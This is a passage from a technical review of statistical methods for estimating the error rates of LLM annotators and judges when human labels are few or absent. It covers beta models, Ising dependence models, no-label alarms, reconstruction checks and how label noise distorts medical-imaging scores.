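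Zhang and Martinez's alternative gives each answer its own chance of being flagged. It assumes that these chances follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, within each of the two hidden groups, faulty answers and sound ones. It also assumes that repeated labels are equally correlated in both groups and that the annotator flags faulty answers more often than sound ones. It generally needs at least five labels per answer.

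This version did much better. On the balanced dataset, its 95% intervals contained the true failure rate in 19 of 21 combinations and the true miss rate in 19. But the intervals for the miss rate were 53 points wide on average. The estimates were also much less accurate when Youden's J was low. Across both datasets, the average error in the failure rate was 2.7 points when J was above 0.8 and 33.5 points when it was below 0.2.

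The 95% intervals for the combined error rate can be unreliable even when the data fit the assumptions. In simulations with ten labels per item, they contained the true value only 56% of the time when the correlation between labels was 0.75, and 36% when it was 0.90. Zhang and Martinez measured correlations from 0.50 to 0.93 on the balanced dataset.

Shared error makes the beta assumption especially important, because a false claim that the annotator passes ten times out of ten gets the same labels as a sound one. The method can only estimate the number of such claims from the assumed shape of the beta curve, and relabelling can't check that shape.

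Human labels helped more. Labelling 10% of the answers reduced the average error in the estimated failure rate from 12.2 to 2.7 points where J was positive. This figure overstates the benefit, as Zhang and Martinez acknowledge, because they chose labelled samples with nearly the same share of correct answers as the full set. The failure rate could be estimated closely from such a sample alone.

*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) uses Ising models to represent dependence between language-model annotators. Each annotator has its own tendency to flag outputs, and each pair has a coupling that makes the two more or less likely to flag the same output. In the most flexible version, the couplings differ between faulty and sound outputs.

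Agreement between annotators can be informative even when their individual labels are not. Suppose every annotator flags half of the faulty outputs and half of the sound ones, but the annotators agree with each other much more on the faulty ones. Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that a method that assumes independence cannot use these labels to tell faulty outputs from sound ones, however many annotators there are. If the method instead models the dependence between annotators correctly, its error rate falls towards zero as the number of annotators grows.

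The proof assumes that the right model of the dependence is already known. In practice the researchers estimate it from unlabelled data, a step their theory doesn't yet cover. They also assume that all the dependence comes from pairs of annotators. Other forms of dependence would fit the same labels but imply a different failure rate, as argued at the start of this section.

In tests with six annotators, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, the method labelled 90% of items correctly for relevance, 79% for toxicity and 68% for summaries, compared with 82%, 72% and 61% for a weighted vote. The gains help with labelling individual items, but the tests did not cover the estimated failure rate, which can become less accurate even as the labels improve.

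The constrained-likelihood method in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* combines a small set of human labels with a large set of annotator labels. It estimates the failure rate, sensitivity and false-alarm rate together, but restricts the last two to set ranges. These ranges are 75% credible intervals computed from the same human labels, so each has a 75% probability of containing the true value, given the labels and a starting assumption.

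The method was tested on toxic comments, where the failures were a classifier's mistakes, and on a language model's unsafe answers. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as tuned prediction-powered inference. Grouping the outputs by the annotator's confidence and applying the method to each group increased the reduction to about 30% when there were few labels. These figures correspond to reductions of about 5% and 16% in the typical size of an error.

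The gains come from ruling out unlikely error rates, which introduces some bias when the true rates are among those ruled out. The researchers prove that fixing the error rates at slightly wrong values causes a bias that doesn't disappear as the data grows. In the running example, with 600 human labels and 100,000 annotations, fixing sensitivity at the borrowed 80% would give an estimate of about 5.8%, because the annotations would outweigh the human labels.

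### Checks that need no labels

A team can sometimes prove that at least one of its annotators is less accurate than required without labelling any outputs itself. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from the fact that two annotators who disagree about an output can't both be perfect. The method goes through every possible composition of the answer key, such as 100 faulty and 900 sound outputs, and checks whether all the annotators could meet the required accuracy. If no composition allows this, at least one annotator falls short.

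The bounds above give a quick version of this check. Suppose a team requires sensitivity and specificity of at least 90% each, and one annotator flags 5% of the outputs while another flags 40%. If the first meets the requirement, the true rate is at most 0.05 / 0.90 = 5.6%. If the second does, the true rate is at least (0.40 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.90 = 33.3%. The true rate can't satisfy both bounds, so at least one annotator fails the requirement, although the check doesn't identify which.

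An alarm is conclusive if each output has one true label, but the absence of an alarm doesn't show that the annotators are correct. Two annotators that pass the same 52 false claims never contradict each other on those claims. Corrada-Emmanuel makes the same point about experts who all agree on a mistaken answer key.

The paper's worked example should not have set off the alarm. In it, two graders label 25 comparisons as a win for the first answer, a win for the second, or a tie, and each grader must be right more than half the time on each label. Both graders could meet that requirement if the correct labels were 7 wins for the first answer, 13 wins for the second and 5 ties.

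### Reconstructing the text from its label

*Validating Large Language Model Annotations* (Hansen, 2026), a working paper for the US Federal Reserve, proposes another way to validate labels without human labels. A language model labels a text, for example by marking a news report as negative in sentiment, and then writes new texts to fit that label. The label passes if the new texts are similar enough in meaning to the original.

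Hansen adds two conditions to avoid circularity. When the model writes new texts for a given label and then labels them, it must recover that label, and texts written for different labels must be clearly different. These conditions can expose a vague task or an inconsistent model. With five levels of sentiment, for example, Claude 4.5 Sonnet recovered the label "mostly negative" in only 5% to 7% of the texts it had written for that label.

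Hansen acknowledges that a model's errors would still pass if it swapped the two labels both when writing texts and when annotating them. Asked for a negative text, it would write a positive one and then label it negative, and the reverse for positive, so the two mistakes would cancel. Hansen considers this highly unlikely, which seems right for sentiment, since a capable model is unlikely to reverse the meanings of "positive" and "negative".

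For factual accuracy, a single error could produce this pattern. Suppose the annotator has wrongly learned that the Wexby ferry closed because of the new bridge. It labels an answer that gives this reason as accurate. It gives the same reason when asked to write an accurate answer and a different one when asked to write an inaccurate answer, then labels both as expected. The false claim could pass every test because the same error affects both the annotator's labels and its writing. Hansen notes that language models use the same network for labelling and writing, and gives this as a reason why a valid annotator should be able to do both. The shared network is also why the check remains circular when the annotator shares the evaluated model's error.

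Hansen compared the test with human labels on sentences from financial news. Among the sentences that met both conditions, there were 84 on which all the human labellers agreed. The published figures imply that the test passed 64 of the 77 labels that matched the human ones (83%) and 5 of the 7 that contradicted them (71%). On 82 sentences where the labellers disagreed, it passed 75% of the matching labels and 55% of the others.

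Hansen suggests that the model may have detected financial implications that people missed, such as those of an order for machinery for a new mill. That is plausible for some of the sentences. But a mistake that the model makes consistently would also pass the test, so the test can't show whether the model or the people were right.

### When the same label errors raise or lower a score

The effect of an annotator's errors also depends on whether they fall on the same items as the evaluated model's errors. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated this for medical imaging in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*. A diagnostic model looks for disease in scans, and a language model produces the reference labels from radiologists' reports.

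In one case, 30% of 10,000 patients have the disease. The language model has 90% sensitivity and specificity, and the diagnostic model has 80% for both. The language model therefore labels 3,400 patients as having the disease, 2,700 correctly and 700 wrongly. The next table shows how the diagnostic model would score against these labels. The first two rows are calculated from the paper's settings because its printed figures for coinciding errors (81.6% and 95.2%) don't match those settings.

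| How the two models' errors fall | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|
| On the same patients as far as possible | 91.2% | 89.4% |
| Independently | 67.6% | 77.3% |
| On different patients as far as possible | 61.8% | 74.2% |

When the errors coincide, the diagnostic model flags 2,400 of the 2,700 patients the language model labelled correctly and all 700 it labelled wrongly. The diagnostic model scores 3,100 out of 3,400, or 91.2%, because 700 of its false alarms count as correct under the reference. When the errors fall on different patients, it matches only 2,100 of the 3,400 labels, even though the language model's error rates are the same in both cases.

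Rare diseases make the problem worse. If 10% of patients have the disease and the language model has 100% sensitivity and 90% specificity, even a perfect diagnostic model would appear to have only 53% sensitivity.

Chavoshi and colleagues conclude that errors in the labels are likely to make diagnostic models look worse than they are. But their simulations assumed that the language model and the diagnostic model err independently, a limitation they acknowledge. A diagnostic model trained on labels from the same language model could learn its mistakes and would then look better than it is.
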